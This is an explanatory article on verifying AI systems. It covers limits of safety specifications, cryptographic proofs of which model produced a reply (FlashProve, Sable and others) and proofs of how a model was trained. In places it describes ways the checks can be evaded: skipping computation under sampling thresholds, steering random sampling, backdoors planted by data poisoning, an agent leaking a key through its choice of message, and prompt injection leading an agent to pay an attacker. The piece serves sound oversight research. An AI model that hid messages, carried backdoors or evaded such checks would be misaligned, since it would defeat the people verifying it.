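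### Harms that are hard to specify

The tank's specification forbids only overflows, so an AI could keep the tank empty and leave the town without water. The company can fix this by adding a minimum water level. A rule such as "never harm anyone" is much harder to specify completely.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as a starting point, that an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. This definition is precise, but someone still has to choose the default, and that choice can change the result. Suppose a robot nurse withholds a painkiller, leaving the patient at 0.4 on a well-being scale from 0 to 1, when the drug would have raised the patient to 0.8. The robot has caused harm if the default is normal hospital care, at 0.6, but not if the default is having no nurse at all, at 0.3.

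Großmann argues that the right specification can also depend on facts that don't exist yet. An AI might help a company improve a protein interaction for a medicine, which seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction. People's values change too, and AI systems may help change them. He concludes that Guaranteed Safe AI remains conditional on its specification and world model, and that an accurate model is a strong assumption in an open environment.

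Ammann replies that most uses don't require a definition of human values, because engineers can list the states a particular system must avoid. A specification for a whole car can forbid collisions, for instance, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes an image show a pedestrian. This works where people can agree in advance which outcomes are unacceptable and can measure them with instruments. It doesn't help with misinformation, one of Dickson's examples, since even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

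AI can help people find gaps in a specification by generating cases where it gives a surprising result, but AI can't settle a disagreement about what the specification should be. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs.

A specification can also be too loose, allowing several safe actions. The AI could then leak information through which one it picks, like the agent that encoded a key in ready-made messages. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI could only give that answer or decline, which limits the leak to one bit.

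### Starting points and probabilities

Even a perfect world model requires data about the initial state of the world. Dickson points out that Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A complete map of one person is therefore a long way off.

Ammann replies that a range is often enough. If the tank's sensor can be wrong by 2 centimetres, the checker can add 2 centimetres to every reading, which leaves a little capacity unused but keeps the proof valid. This works because each new reading limits the error again. In a chaotic system, errors grow. An error of 0.1 that doubles at every step reaches 0.8 after three steps and more than 100 after ten. Shorter predictions help, but Ammann accepts that the approach is poorly suited to problems dominated by chaos.

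Dickson also takes proponents to be promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can itself allow some probability of harm. That answers the objection for a tank, where a company could reasonably accept a small risk of overflow each year. It is less reassuring for a machine that makes DNA. Dickson notes that knowing the machine has only a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is far less useful than a guarantee that it won't.

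Finally, Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. The problem is worse for an AI service on the internet, where the customer never sees the computer and the company could secretly run a different model. Ammann proposes tying the proof to the system with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware.

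## Cryptographic proofs of which model produced an output

Someone who uses an AI model over the internet sees only the text that comes back. A company whose servers are busy might answer with a smaller model than the one it advertises. A routing service, which passes requests on to other companies, might do the same to save money, and an intruder could change the reply on its way to the user. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that even high-quality text doesn't reliably show which model produced it.

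A cryptographic proof of inference addresses this problem. Inference means running a model after training. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and then sends a proof with each reply. The proof supports one claim:

```
the committed weights, given this prompt and this random seed,
produce this reply
```

The adversary is the provider, or anyone who has taken over its servers. The check should reject a false claim no matter what software they run. The user doesn't need the weights, but has to trust the checking program, the cryptography and the source of the commitment.

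Auditors could also use these proofs. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that they would show whether the model in use is the one that outsiders evaluated or a modified version, for which the evaluation results no longer hold. AI companies also have a reason to want these proofs, since a failed check could expose an insider who tampers with a model.

### Rewriting the model in whole numbers

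Proof systems check exact equations, but language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. If a computer keeps three digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. But adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. A graphics processor may change the order of its additions when it handles several requests together, so the same model can give slightly different results for the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services don't give repeatable answers even when they always choose the most probable token.

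*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) avoids this by converting the model to whole numbers. Each weight becomes a number from −127 to 127, and the weights in each column share a power-of-two scale. The converted model has no floating-point steps, so a given prompt and seed have at most one correct reply.

Each step of the calculation then becomes a condition that a program can check. For example, the provider might claim that 45 divided by 8 rounds to 6. The claim is correct if 45 + 4 − 8 × 6 lies between 0 and 7, and it equals 1. For the false answer 5, the result is 9, which is outside the range.

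To save time, proof systems keep only each number's remainder after dividing by a large prime, about 2.1 billion in Sable. This can make false equations look true. With the prime 101, for instance, 60 + 50 wraps around to 9. A provider could use this to change the model's calculation and still pass the check. Solberg therefore sets limits on the numbers in every condition and proves that they stay too small to wrap around.

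### Checking a long sum with a few questions

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. A technique called sumcheck lets a user confirm a sum without repeating the addition.

Suppose the provider claims that the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 4 add up to 7. It labels each number with two bits and finds a formula that gives the right number for every label:

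```
g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂

g(0,0) = 0     g(1,0) = 1     g(0,1) = 2     g(1,1) = 4
```

The formula also has values at other inputs, such as g(3, 4), and the check relies on these:

1. The provider adds up g for both values of x₂ but leaves x₁ as an unknown, X. It sends the result, 3X + 2.
2. The user puts in 0 and 1 and gets 2 + 5 = 7, as claimed. The user then picks a random number, say 3, for which 3X + 2 is 11.
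3. The provider sends g(3, Y), which is 5Y + 3. The user puts in 0 and 1 again and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as required. The user picks another random number, say 4, for which 5Y + 3 is 23.
4. The user calculates g(3, 4) = 3 + 8 + 12 = 23. The numbers match, so the user accepts the sum.

A provider who claims a total of 8 has to send a different line, such as 4X + 2, which gives 2 + 6 = 8. At X = 3 this line gives 14, although the true value is 11. The provider now has to justify 14 and might send 8Y + 3, which gives 3 + 11 = 14. At Y = 4 this line gives 35, but g(3, 4) is 23, so the user rejects the claim.

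Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false line from the provider passes the check only if the user's random number falls where the two lines cross. With n rounds, formulas of degree at most d and F possible random numbers, the chance of accepting a false sum is at most nd/F. Thirty rounds are enough for a sum of 2^30 terms, or about a billion. Sable draws its random numbers from about 2^124 possibilities, so with 30 rounds and a degree of 3, the chance is less than one in 10^35.

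In a real proof, the user can't calculate the last value because it depends on the weights. Instead, the provider opens the commitment at that random point by revealing a single value with evidence that it matches the commitment. Each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the proof works backwards through the model to the prompt, which the user already knows.

The user doesn't have to take part while the provider makes the proof. The software derives each "random" number by hashing everything the provider has sent so far, so the provider can't choose the numbers freely. But the provider can keep changing its data and trying again. Solberg calculates an overall error of 2^−103 for each attempt, so a provider who made 2^60 attempts would have at most a 2^−43 chance of success, or about one in nine trillion.

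### Using tables for everything else

Some steps are hard to express as sums and products. Attention, for example, uses exponentials to turn scores into weights. For these steps, the system has a fixed table of inputs and their correct outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

The proof first combines each pair into one number. Suppose the table then contains 1, 2 and 3, and the model's calculation used 2, 2 and 3. The provider commits to how often it used each entry, and only then does the system draw a random number Z. The check is:

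```
1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3)  =  2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3)
```

The left side adds a fraction for each value used, and the right side adds a fraction for each table entry, multiplied by that entry's count. If Z is 5, both sides equal 7/6. If the provider had used 4 instead of 3, the left side would be 5/3. No set of counts could then make the two sides equal for more than a few values of Z. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can confirm them.

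Remainder arithmetic also lets a provider cheat here by repeating a false value a number of times equal to the prime. The value's fractions then add up to zero, so the check misses it. A calculation over 16,384 tokens in Sable needs about 720 billion lookups, far more than the prime, so Solberg splits them into groups that are too small for this trick.

### What the fastest systems prove

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took about 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with up to 13 billion parameters. According to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), zkLLM's proof covered only some components of the calculation. The DeepProve system proves every token of a reply, at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Google's Gemma 3.

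Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 and tested it on a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and the proof has to cover only those. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), an earlier system also proved Maverick's output but needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

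That speed depends on proving 24 requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 17 tokens a second for a single request. The provider also has to spend about 39 minutes preparing the commitment, which then covers roughly 16 million requests.

The figure of 110 tokens a second counts all the text the model processes. By default, FlashProve runs a window of up to 1,024 tokens through the model and checks only that the next token is the model's most probable choice. Proving a full window therefore takes about nine seconds and checks only one token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser rule. Solberg also notes that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and that it accepts a truncated reply as complete.

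Sable checks more, with a proof that covers every generated token, the rule for when to stop and the random choices between tokens. The stopping rule matters because cutting a reply short can reverse its meaning, as when "this contract is safe to sign unless you rent the building" ends after "sign".

A provider who controls a model's random choices can steer its reply. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, a provider who picks the random number can make the model output "no" every time. In Sable, the number comes from a hash that includes a value the user chooses. A provider could still refuse to answer until the user sends a value that produces the reply the provider wants, so Solberg suggests counting refusals.

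| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens checked | One by default | Every generated token |
| Random sampling | Not checked | Checked |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | 135–346 MiB |
| Time to check a proof | 17–21 seconds | 19–40 seconds |
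| Computing compared with inference | About 70–95 times | 41–50 times |

*The cost figures use different baselines. FlashProve's compares it with standard serving software, and Sable's with its own whole-number version of the model.*

A Sable proof takes about 90 times as long as inference with standard software running the model at 8-bit precision, so the two systems' overheads are closer than they appear in the table. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public prices for a graphics processor.

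Each of Sable's proofs also reveals a little about the weights. Someone who collected about 19,000 of them could reconstruct the whole model, so a company that wants to keep its weights secret can't use the system as it stands. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, so they don't reveal anything about the weights.

Few customers would pay for a proof of every reply, but they could ask for proofs of a random selection after receiving the replies. If a provider used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, checking 100 random replies would catch it with 99.4% probability. With FlashProve, proving one reply in a hundred would add roughly 70% to 95% to the provider's computation, while proving every reply would multiply it by 70 or more.

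### Trusting the checking program

A mistake in the provider's proof-making program could leak the weights, but it can't make an honest checker accept a false claim. A mistake in the checker is more serious for users. Anthropic's team therefore wrote machine-checked proofs in Lean that FlashProve's protocol is sound and reveals nothing beyond the claim being proved. They also built two checkers, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++ for daily use.

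Lean has verified that the slow checker accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem. The evidence for the fast checker is that it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and compare the three.

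### The model in the proof and the model in use

These proofs apply to a whole-number version of the model, but providers normally serve a floating-point version. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B predicted the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick predicted a different token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

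The whole-number version can perform almost as well as the original. Solberg's conversions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But the two versions can still give different replies, because one different token can change everything after it. If the two versions of Maverick disagreed independently at 6.8% of positions, they would produce the same 50-token reply only about 3% of the time. Real replies would probably match more often, since a model's own wording tends to be more predictable than an encyclopaedia's. Even so, an honest provider would often be unable to prove what it had sent.

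The provider could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to its users. Solberg built software that does so, and it takes 1.9 seconds to read about 4,000 tokens and write 16, compared with about 1.1 seconds for standard software. Customers would then get an exact guarantee about a slower and slightly different model, and the provider would have to give up software that engineers have spent years speeding up.

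Another option is to keep the floating-point model and accept small differences in the check. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explains why this is hard to combine with secrecy. If rounding sometimes makes an honest proof fail, each failure reveals something about the model's hidden calculations, and an attacker who sends enough prompts can learn from the pattern.

Whole-number arithmetic also limits the start-up Attestable's system. The company calls this limitation temporary and describes its published speeds as early results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

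### Checking a random part of the calculation

Checking only some of the steps takes less computation. The provider records the intermediate values of its calculation, hashes them, and then hashes the results in groups until one short value is left. That short value commits the provider to every recorded value. When the user asks to check a few of them, the provider has to reveal values that match the commitment.

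*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) proposes checking a random path through the network. The user picks one output and confirms that it follows from the values feeding into it, then picks one of those values and checks it the same way, continuing back to the input. Checking isolated values works less well, because two models' calculations tend to differ mostly in the later layers.

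This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, the check caught every substitute that behaved very differently from the promised model. But the guarantee is much weaker than that of a full proof, because it rests on measured differences between models and the researchers tried only a few ways of faking a calculation. The revealed values also leak information about the model. CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, also has the provider commit first and answer audits later, but it is meant for models with public weights.

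FlashProve-Next tries to combine spot checks with secrecy. It is by an independent researcher, not Anthropic. The provider runs its usual floating-point software, which records values as it goes. Afterwards, a separate program proves that each step in a random sample is correct to within its expected rounding error. Each check starts from the recorded values, so rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

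If a share σ of the computation is bad, one random sample misses it with probability 1 − σ. The chance that k samples catch it is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − σ)^k
```

If half the computation is bad, 10 samples catch the provider 99.9% of the time. If a tenth is bad, 10 samples catch the provider only 65% of the time, and reaching 99% takes 44 samples. Steps that use more compute are more likely to be sampled, so σ measures the share of compute rather than the share of steps.

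A provider can also retry in secret until the samples happen to miss the bad steps. Song allows for 2^64 attempts. At a threshold of 50%, 105 samples give each attempt a 2^−105 chance of success, so all the attempts together have a chance of at most 2^−41. The design draws three such groups of samples. Lower thresholds need many more:

| Bad share that the check must catch | Samples | Relative cost of the proof |
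|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

*Figures from Song, for a design that allows a false claim to pass with a probability of at most 2^−40.*

There is no security guarantee below the threshold, although random samples may hit some of the skipped or altered steps. Song warns that at the default setting of 50%, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still be within the rules.

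Song chose this setting to catch common ways of saving money. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every step wrong, which far exceeds the threshold. But an attacker who wants to change a medical answer may need to alter only one word, such as "not". The default setting therefore suits a customer worried about being overcharged much better than one worried about sabotage.

### Results and goals in FlashProve-Next

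Song labels claims as definitions, proofs, assumptions, measurements, estimates or open questions, which helps readers see how much of the system exists. In the measurements, the rounding limits rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix calculations from five models. The system also passed all 14 cheating tests. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, using a weaker setting with 153 samples and random numbers from an outside source.

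The work on larger models is less complete. A run on a model with 4 billion parameters used a development setting with far fewer samples. A test with live serving software on a 30-billion-parameter model produced a proof in 1.49 seconds, but it covered only one part of the protocol and used public weights. These tests don't yet show how much computation it would take to prove replies from a large model with secret weights.

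Other figures are targets, such as Song's goal that an honest provider fail no more than about once in a million replies. The rejection tests alone can't confirm this. Even with no failures in 1.85 million blocks, the true rate could be about 1.6 failures per million blocks, and a proof with 315 samples might then fail once in 2,000 replies. Song therefore also relies on calculated limits on the rounding error of each operation.

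Another target is that a provider who cheats within the rounding limits should save less than 10% of the computing. Song excludes one known way of cheating, which is to ignore earlier tokens that receive very little attention. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, this could save 34% to 55% of the computing on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more value for each attention calculation reduced the saving to between 19% and 37%.

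Song estimates that a more elaborate cheat could save about 70% of the work of reading a prompt. The provider would set the model's internal values for the prompt to zero after the first few layers, so that the later steps remain consistent with each other. Song considers this too exotic to guard against in the first version and hasn't measured how much it would damage the replies.

### What a valid proof leaves open

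All these systems can prove which model produced an output, but not that the model or its output is trustworthy. If the company that sold a bank its loan model planted a backdoor, as in the example from Goldwasser and colleagues, every loan decision could come with a valid proof, including those that used the backdoor. The proof would also be valid for a false medical answer or a harmful instruction, as long as the committed model produced it.

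A commitment is useful only if it is tied to something the user already knows. If a model's weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment from them. If the weights are secret, users could rely on an evaluator who received proofs during testing and then published the commitment with the results. If the commitment comes only from the provider, users learn only that the same model produced each reply. Showing how the developer trained the model or how well it scored requires further proofs.

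Many companies place hidden instructions before a user's prompt, and these can also change how a model behaves. Sable requires the user to see the whole text, including these instructions, or reject the proof. FlashProve-Next includes the instructions in the commitment, so the provider can keep them secret but can't swap them without changing the commitment.

A proof also covers only the reply it comes with, so a company could prove some replies and use other chips for something else. This limits a use that Constantin reports, in which regulators might use FlashProve to check that a company's chips are running approved models. Song accepts that the proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, but not which processor carried it out. To know what all the chips are doing, a regulator would need an inventory of the hardware and some way to account for the time the chips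 spend on other work.

Statements signed by hardware, fingerprints of a model's internal values and some other methods take less computation than these proofs. Each requires users to trust another party, such as a chip maker or an auditor who holds the weights.

### Agents and tool calls

An agent's reply may depend on dozens of earlier messages and tool results, so a proof of the last step is not enough if the provider can change the history. In FlashProve-Next's design, each reply includes a short value that fixes the state of the conversation. The next proof has to start from that value, which stops the provider from quietly dropping an earlier message. A fresh value from the user stops the provider from reusing an old reply.

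The design also keeps the user's words, tool results and control markers in separate segments. As with StruQ, an attacker can't forge the markers, but the model may still obey instructions in the attacker's text. If the model follows a hidden instruction to send the attacker money, the provider can still produce a valid proof that the committed model did so.

The proof would still help in the investigation afterwards, since it would rule out that someone had swapped the model or changed its reply. Preventing the payment requires restricting the agent's actions, for example with permission checks like those in CaMeL.

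Song's guarantee does not cover whether tool results are true. Suppose an agent asks a bank's website for an account balance before approving a purchase, and the provider invents a balance of $10,000. The proof can show that the model used that figure, but not that the bank supplied it. The bank could prevent this by signing its answer, as long as the proof or the user checks the signature. The provider could still invent the contents of unsigned websites and files.

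Long histories also make agents' outputs expensive to prove. FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens is too short for most agent work. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens, but a proof covering that many tokens takes about 400 seconds and costs 28 cents. Proving 20 agent steps of that length separately would take more than two hours and cost about $5.60. For now, it makes more sense to prove only the steps with serious consequences, such as approving a payment.

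## Proofs of how a model was trained

A valid proof of inference can come from a model with a backdoor, so customers and regulators may also want evidence about how the developer made the model. People often run together three claims that a developer could try to prove:

- the weights came from a particular dataset and training procedure;
- the training run used no more than a stated amount of computing;
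- the finished model reaches a stated score on a test.

A hospital that worries about someone slipping extra data into its diagnostic model needs proof of what data the model was trained on. A regulator that applies stricter rules to larger training runs needs proof of how much computation the training used. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, but Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that regulators have to rely on developers' own reports. A buyer who wants to know whether the model is good enough needs proof of how it performed on a test. A model can stay under the threshold and pass the test while containing a backdoor, so proofs of computation and performance don't establish what data was used.

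In all three cases the adversary is the developer, who controls the training computers.

### Proving every step

A full proof of training supports the first claim. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a proof that a private model results from running a public training procedure on a committed dataset. Every calculation in the run becomes a condition to check.

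Take a model with one weight, which multiplies its input by that weight. The weight is 2, and the training example has an input of 3 and a correct answer of 9:

```
forward pass:    prediction = 2 × 3 = 6
backward pass:   error = 6 − 9 = −3,   gradient = −3 × 3 = −9
update:          new weight = 2 − 0.1 × (−9) = 2.9
```

The gradient gives the direction in which to move the weight, and 0.1 is the agreed step size. The proof shows that each line is correct, that the example belongs to the committed dataset, and that the next step starts from 2.9. A developer who substitutes 2.5 can't satisfy the last equation. Training a real model repeats this for millions or billions of weights, and sumcheck can confirm the long sums.

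*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined these proofs and demonstrated them on logistic regression, a simple statistical model. A 2024 system called Kaizen extended full proofs to VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take about 2.9 years. More machines could shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

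That estimate depends heavily on the network and the proof system. *zkDL* (2023) describes a system that proves an update to a network of about the same size in less than a second, so 100,000 steps would take at most a little over a day. But if the proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 10 billion parameters would again need up to 17 minutes a step.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove, because a common method trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that a system called VeriLoRA proves one fine-tuning step in 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At the slower rate, proving 1,000 steps would take nearly three days, which a company might accept for an important model. The proof would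 not cover how the original weights were trained.

Full proofs also restrict how the developer trains. Like most proofs of inference, they usually require whole-number arithmetic. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that the work of proving every iteration grows with the length of the training run. ZKBoost uses a shortcut to certify decision trees, which classify data through a series of yes-or-no questions. It checks that each question in the finished trees was the best choice for the committed data, without repeating the search that found it. It is hard to see an equivalent for a large neural network, whose final weights depend on its random starting point and the order of its training examples.

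### Rerunning part of the training

Proof-of-learning, introduced in 2021, uses spot checks instead of a cryptographic proof. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records the training examples used between checkpoints. A checker repeats the training for some of these intervals and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights occupies about 810 gigabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would fill about 810 terabytes. The checker must also see the weights and the data. Because rounding differs between computers, the checker has to accept a result that is only close to the saved one, and a dishonest developer can try to hide changes within that tolerance. Xia and colleagues therefore class the guarantee as statistical, not cryptographic.

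Optimistic verification accepts a run unless someone disputes it. An auditor repeats the whole run, and both the trainer and the auditor keep a hash of the weights after every step. If their final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from halfway through. If those match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. They keep halving the range in this way until they find the first step on which they disagree, which takes about 17 comparisons for 100,000 steps. A referee then repeats only that step to see who is right.

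The referee needs little computing power, but the auditor needs as much as the developer. At least one of the parties repeating the training run also has to be honest, because if the developer and the only auditor collude, nobody raises a dispute.

Hashes make rounding a bigger problem, because even the smallest difference changes the whole hash. One remedy is to calculate more precisely than necessary and then round. Two computers that get 2.3001 and 2.2999 both record 2.3. But 2.3501 and 2.3499 round to 2.4 and 2.3, so the developer also has to record which way it rounded such borderline values. Another remedy is to make every computer add numbers in the same order, which slows training down.

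### Checking one update in a hundred

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a cheaper form of spot check, which they developed at Stanford, New York University and Microsoft Research. A recording program runs alongside the training software and handles each update as follows:

1. It takes short fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser state, the running averages that guide later updates. It also hashes the data that the developer declares.
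2. The training software performs the update, and the program takes new fingerprints.
3. The program then draws a random number that depends on everything recorded so far. With a probability of 1%, it repeats the update using the declared data and compares the results.
4. It signs the record and links it to the previous one. The next update must start from the same fingerprints.

The developer therefore has to commit to each result before learning whether the program will check it. A developer who starts again after an unlucky draw counts as having failed.

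The fingerprints are sums of the model's weights, each multiplied by a fixed number. For the weights 3 and 5 and the multipliers 2 and 1, the fingerprint is 11. Changing either weight alone changes the fingerprint, so someone cheating has to change both, for instance to 4 and 3, to keep it at 11. Real fingerprints use many sets of multipliers, so someone cheating has to change many weights at once.

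If 100 updates secretly use undeclared data, the chance that the program checks none of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 500 updates, it is 0.7%. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the system caught nearly all tampering on the scale that earlier research had found effective for poisoning, but they spread the tampering evenly through the run. A developer who limited it to ten updates would escape detection about 90% of the time, though the poisoning might not work as well.

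The proven guarantee is much weaker against someone who edits the weights directly while preserving the fingerprint. When the program repeats an update, it compares the fingerprints, the optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. If someone edits 1,000 weights in a model with 2 billion, the theorem guarantees only about a one-in-200-million chance of detection per altered update. Liu and Sharma tried to exploit this on a model with 100 million parameters and found no edit that meaningfully changed its outputs without also changing the fingerprint. They tested only one set of attacks, so a better attack might still succeed.

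With the system running, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Full cryptographic proofs add far more overhead.

The low overhead depends on trusting the recording program, which runs on the developer's own computer. Liu and Sharma distribute it in a scrambled form and assume that the developer can't extract its secrets or modify it unnoticed. They asked an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, to forge a record, and it failed after eight hours, but they didn't do a full professional audit. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace this assumption, but it would add much more overhead.

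Liu and Sharma want to use the records for public leaderboards, where researchers could show that they hadn't trained on the test questions. The scrambled program seems adequate for that, but a government checking compliance with a treaty would face developers with far more money and a stronger motive to break the program.

### A design for the largest runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system for training runs that cost around $100 million. The developer first commits to the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, the developer's computers publish hashes of selected intermediate values, while the auditor's devices hash the traffic between machines. These devices make it harder for a developer to invent consistent records for a run that never happened.

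The auditor later picks a step and random values from it. The developer repeats the step and gives a zero-knowledge proof that those values follow from the committed data and procedure. The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic the chips performed, including the rounding, and keeps the model's design secret.

If 1% of the values are wrong, an auditor who checks 4,605 of them at random has a probability of about 10^−20 of finding no errors. If only 0.1% are wrong, that probability rises to 1%, and the auditor would need ten times as many samples to bring it back to about 10^−20.

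Much of the proposal has yet to be built:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Forcing a fixed order of calculation slows training by 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Hashing intermediate values slows training by 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for improved software |
| The total slowdown for a 405-billion-parameter model is about 2–10% | Estimated |
| Proving one complete step of that model takes 7 hours on 1,024 graphics processors | Estimated |
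| A deployable proof of concept is possible within about 36 months | Forecast |

*From Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.*

The measured slowdown rose with the length of the training texts and applies to only one way of dividing a model between processors. For another method common in the largest runs, existing ways of fixing the order cut communication speed between processors in the same machine by 64% to 89%. The researchers hope that custom software will avoid this loss.

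A more basic uncertainty is the backward pass, because nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this proof as one of 13 open problems. The first target is a model with just 1 million parameters, and they say they would have to redesign the protocol if this failed. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, or models such as Llama 4 Maverick that use only some of their parameters for each token.

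The proposal looks more convincing as a way to check a computing limit. Each proof would add the operations in a step to a running total and show that the total was still below the declared maximum. Large violations would also be easy to detect. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, about half the steps would use undeclared data, and the chance that seven random checks would all miss those steps is (1/2)^7, or about 0.8%. The auditor's devices could also detect extra steps by counting network traffic, without any cryptographic proof.

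### Proving only the score

zkLLMPoT drops the training steps altogether and proves how well the finished model performs. If the developer knew the test questions beforehand, it could train the model on them, so the order of events matters:

1. The auditor chooses how to calculate the score and what range is acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and reveals them.
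4. The developer runs the committed model on them and proves the score in zero knowledge.

The usual score is the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. If the model gives the two correct tokens in a short test probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.25, or about 2.08. A better model would have a lower loss. An auditor could also test for unfairness by comparing the loss on texts about two groups of people. Once the developer has seen the test questions, the auditor needs new ones for the next model.

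The amount of computation the proof needs doesn't depend on how long training took. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues report a proving time of 131 seconds and a checking time of less than half a second. They calculated the proving time by adding up separate benchmarks of the main operations on artificial inputs, and they estimated some of the parts from measurements at other sizes, so it isn't the time for a complete proof of a real model's score.

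The 131 seconds cover a single text of 512 tokens. At the same rate, a test with 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours. Committing to the weights would take roughly another half hour, but the developer has to do it only once per model.

zkLLMPoT doesn't show how a model was trained, although its name refers to proof of training. A company could steal a competitor's weights, commit to them and prove an excellent score. A model with a backdoor would also pass, unless the auditor included the trigger in the test. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a general guarantee of safety or provenance.

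### A valid proof of poisoned training

Full proofs of training don't solve the backdoor problem either. Suppose an attacker changes the correct answer in the one-weight example from 9 to 3 before the developer commits to the data:

```
forward pass:    prediction = 2 × 3 = 6
backward pass:   error = 6 − 3 = 3,   gradient = 3 × 3 = 9
update:          new weight = 2 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.1
```

Every line is correct and the example is in the committed dataset, so the proof is valid. It certifies that the developer carried out the training correctly, even though the example's answer is wrong. A full proof for a language model would likewise certify training that included the 250 documents that installed a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, as long as those documents were in the dataset from the start.

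The developer therefore needs separate proofs about the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties a training proof to a written policy, such as a list of permitted examples and quotas for different kinds of data. The proof fails if the developer uses a forbidden example or exceeds a quota. A bank could use this approach to check that a contractor trained only on approved customer records. The bank would publish a commitment to those records, and the contractor would prove that every training example was among them.

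Training Witnesses can also help show that a particular text was absent from the training data, because its records include a hash of every passage of a fixed length. Checking these hashes can detect exact copies of test questions but not reworded ones, which have different hashes.

A proof that data came from an approved source doesn't show that the data is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can show that the report came from the right website, but not that it is raining. If anyone can edit an approved source, as with much of the web, it can still contain poisoned data.

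Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier flags no more than a certain share of a random sample. This could reveal a dataset full of pornography, but it would be poor at finding a few poisoned documents. If poisoned documents were as rare as poisoned tokens were in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, a sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1.6% chance of including any. The classifier would then have to recognise the poison, a weakness this method shares with monitoring.

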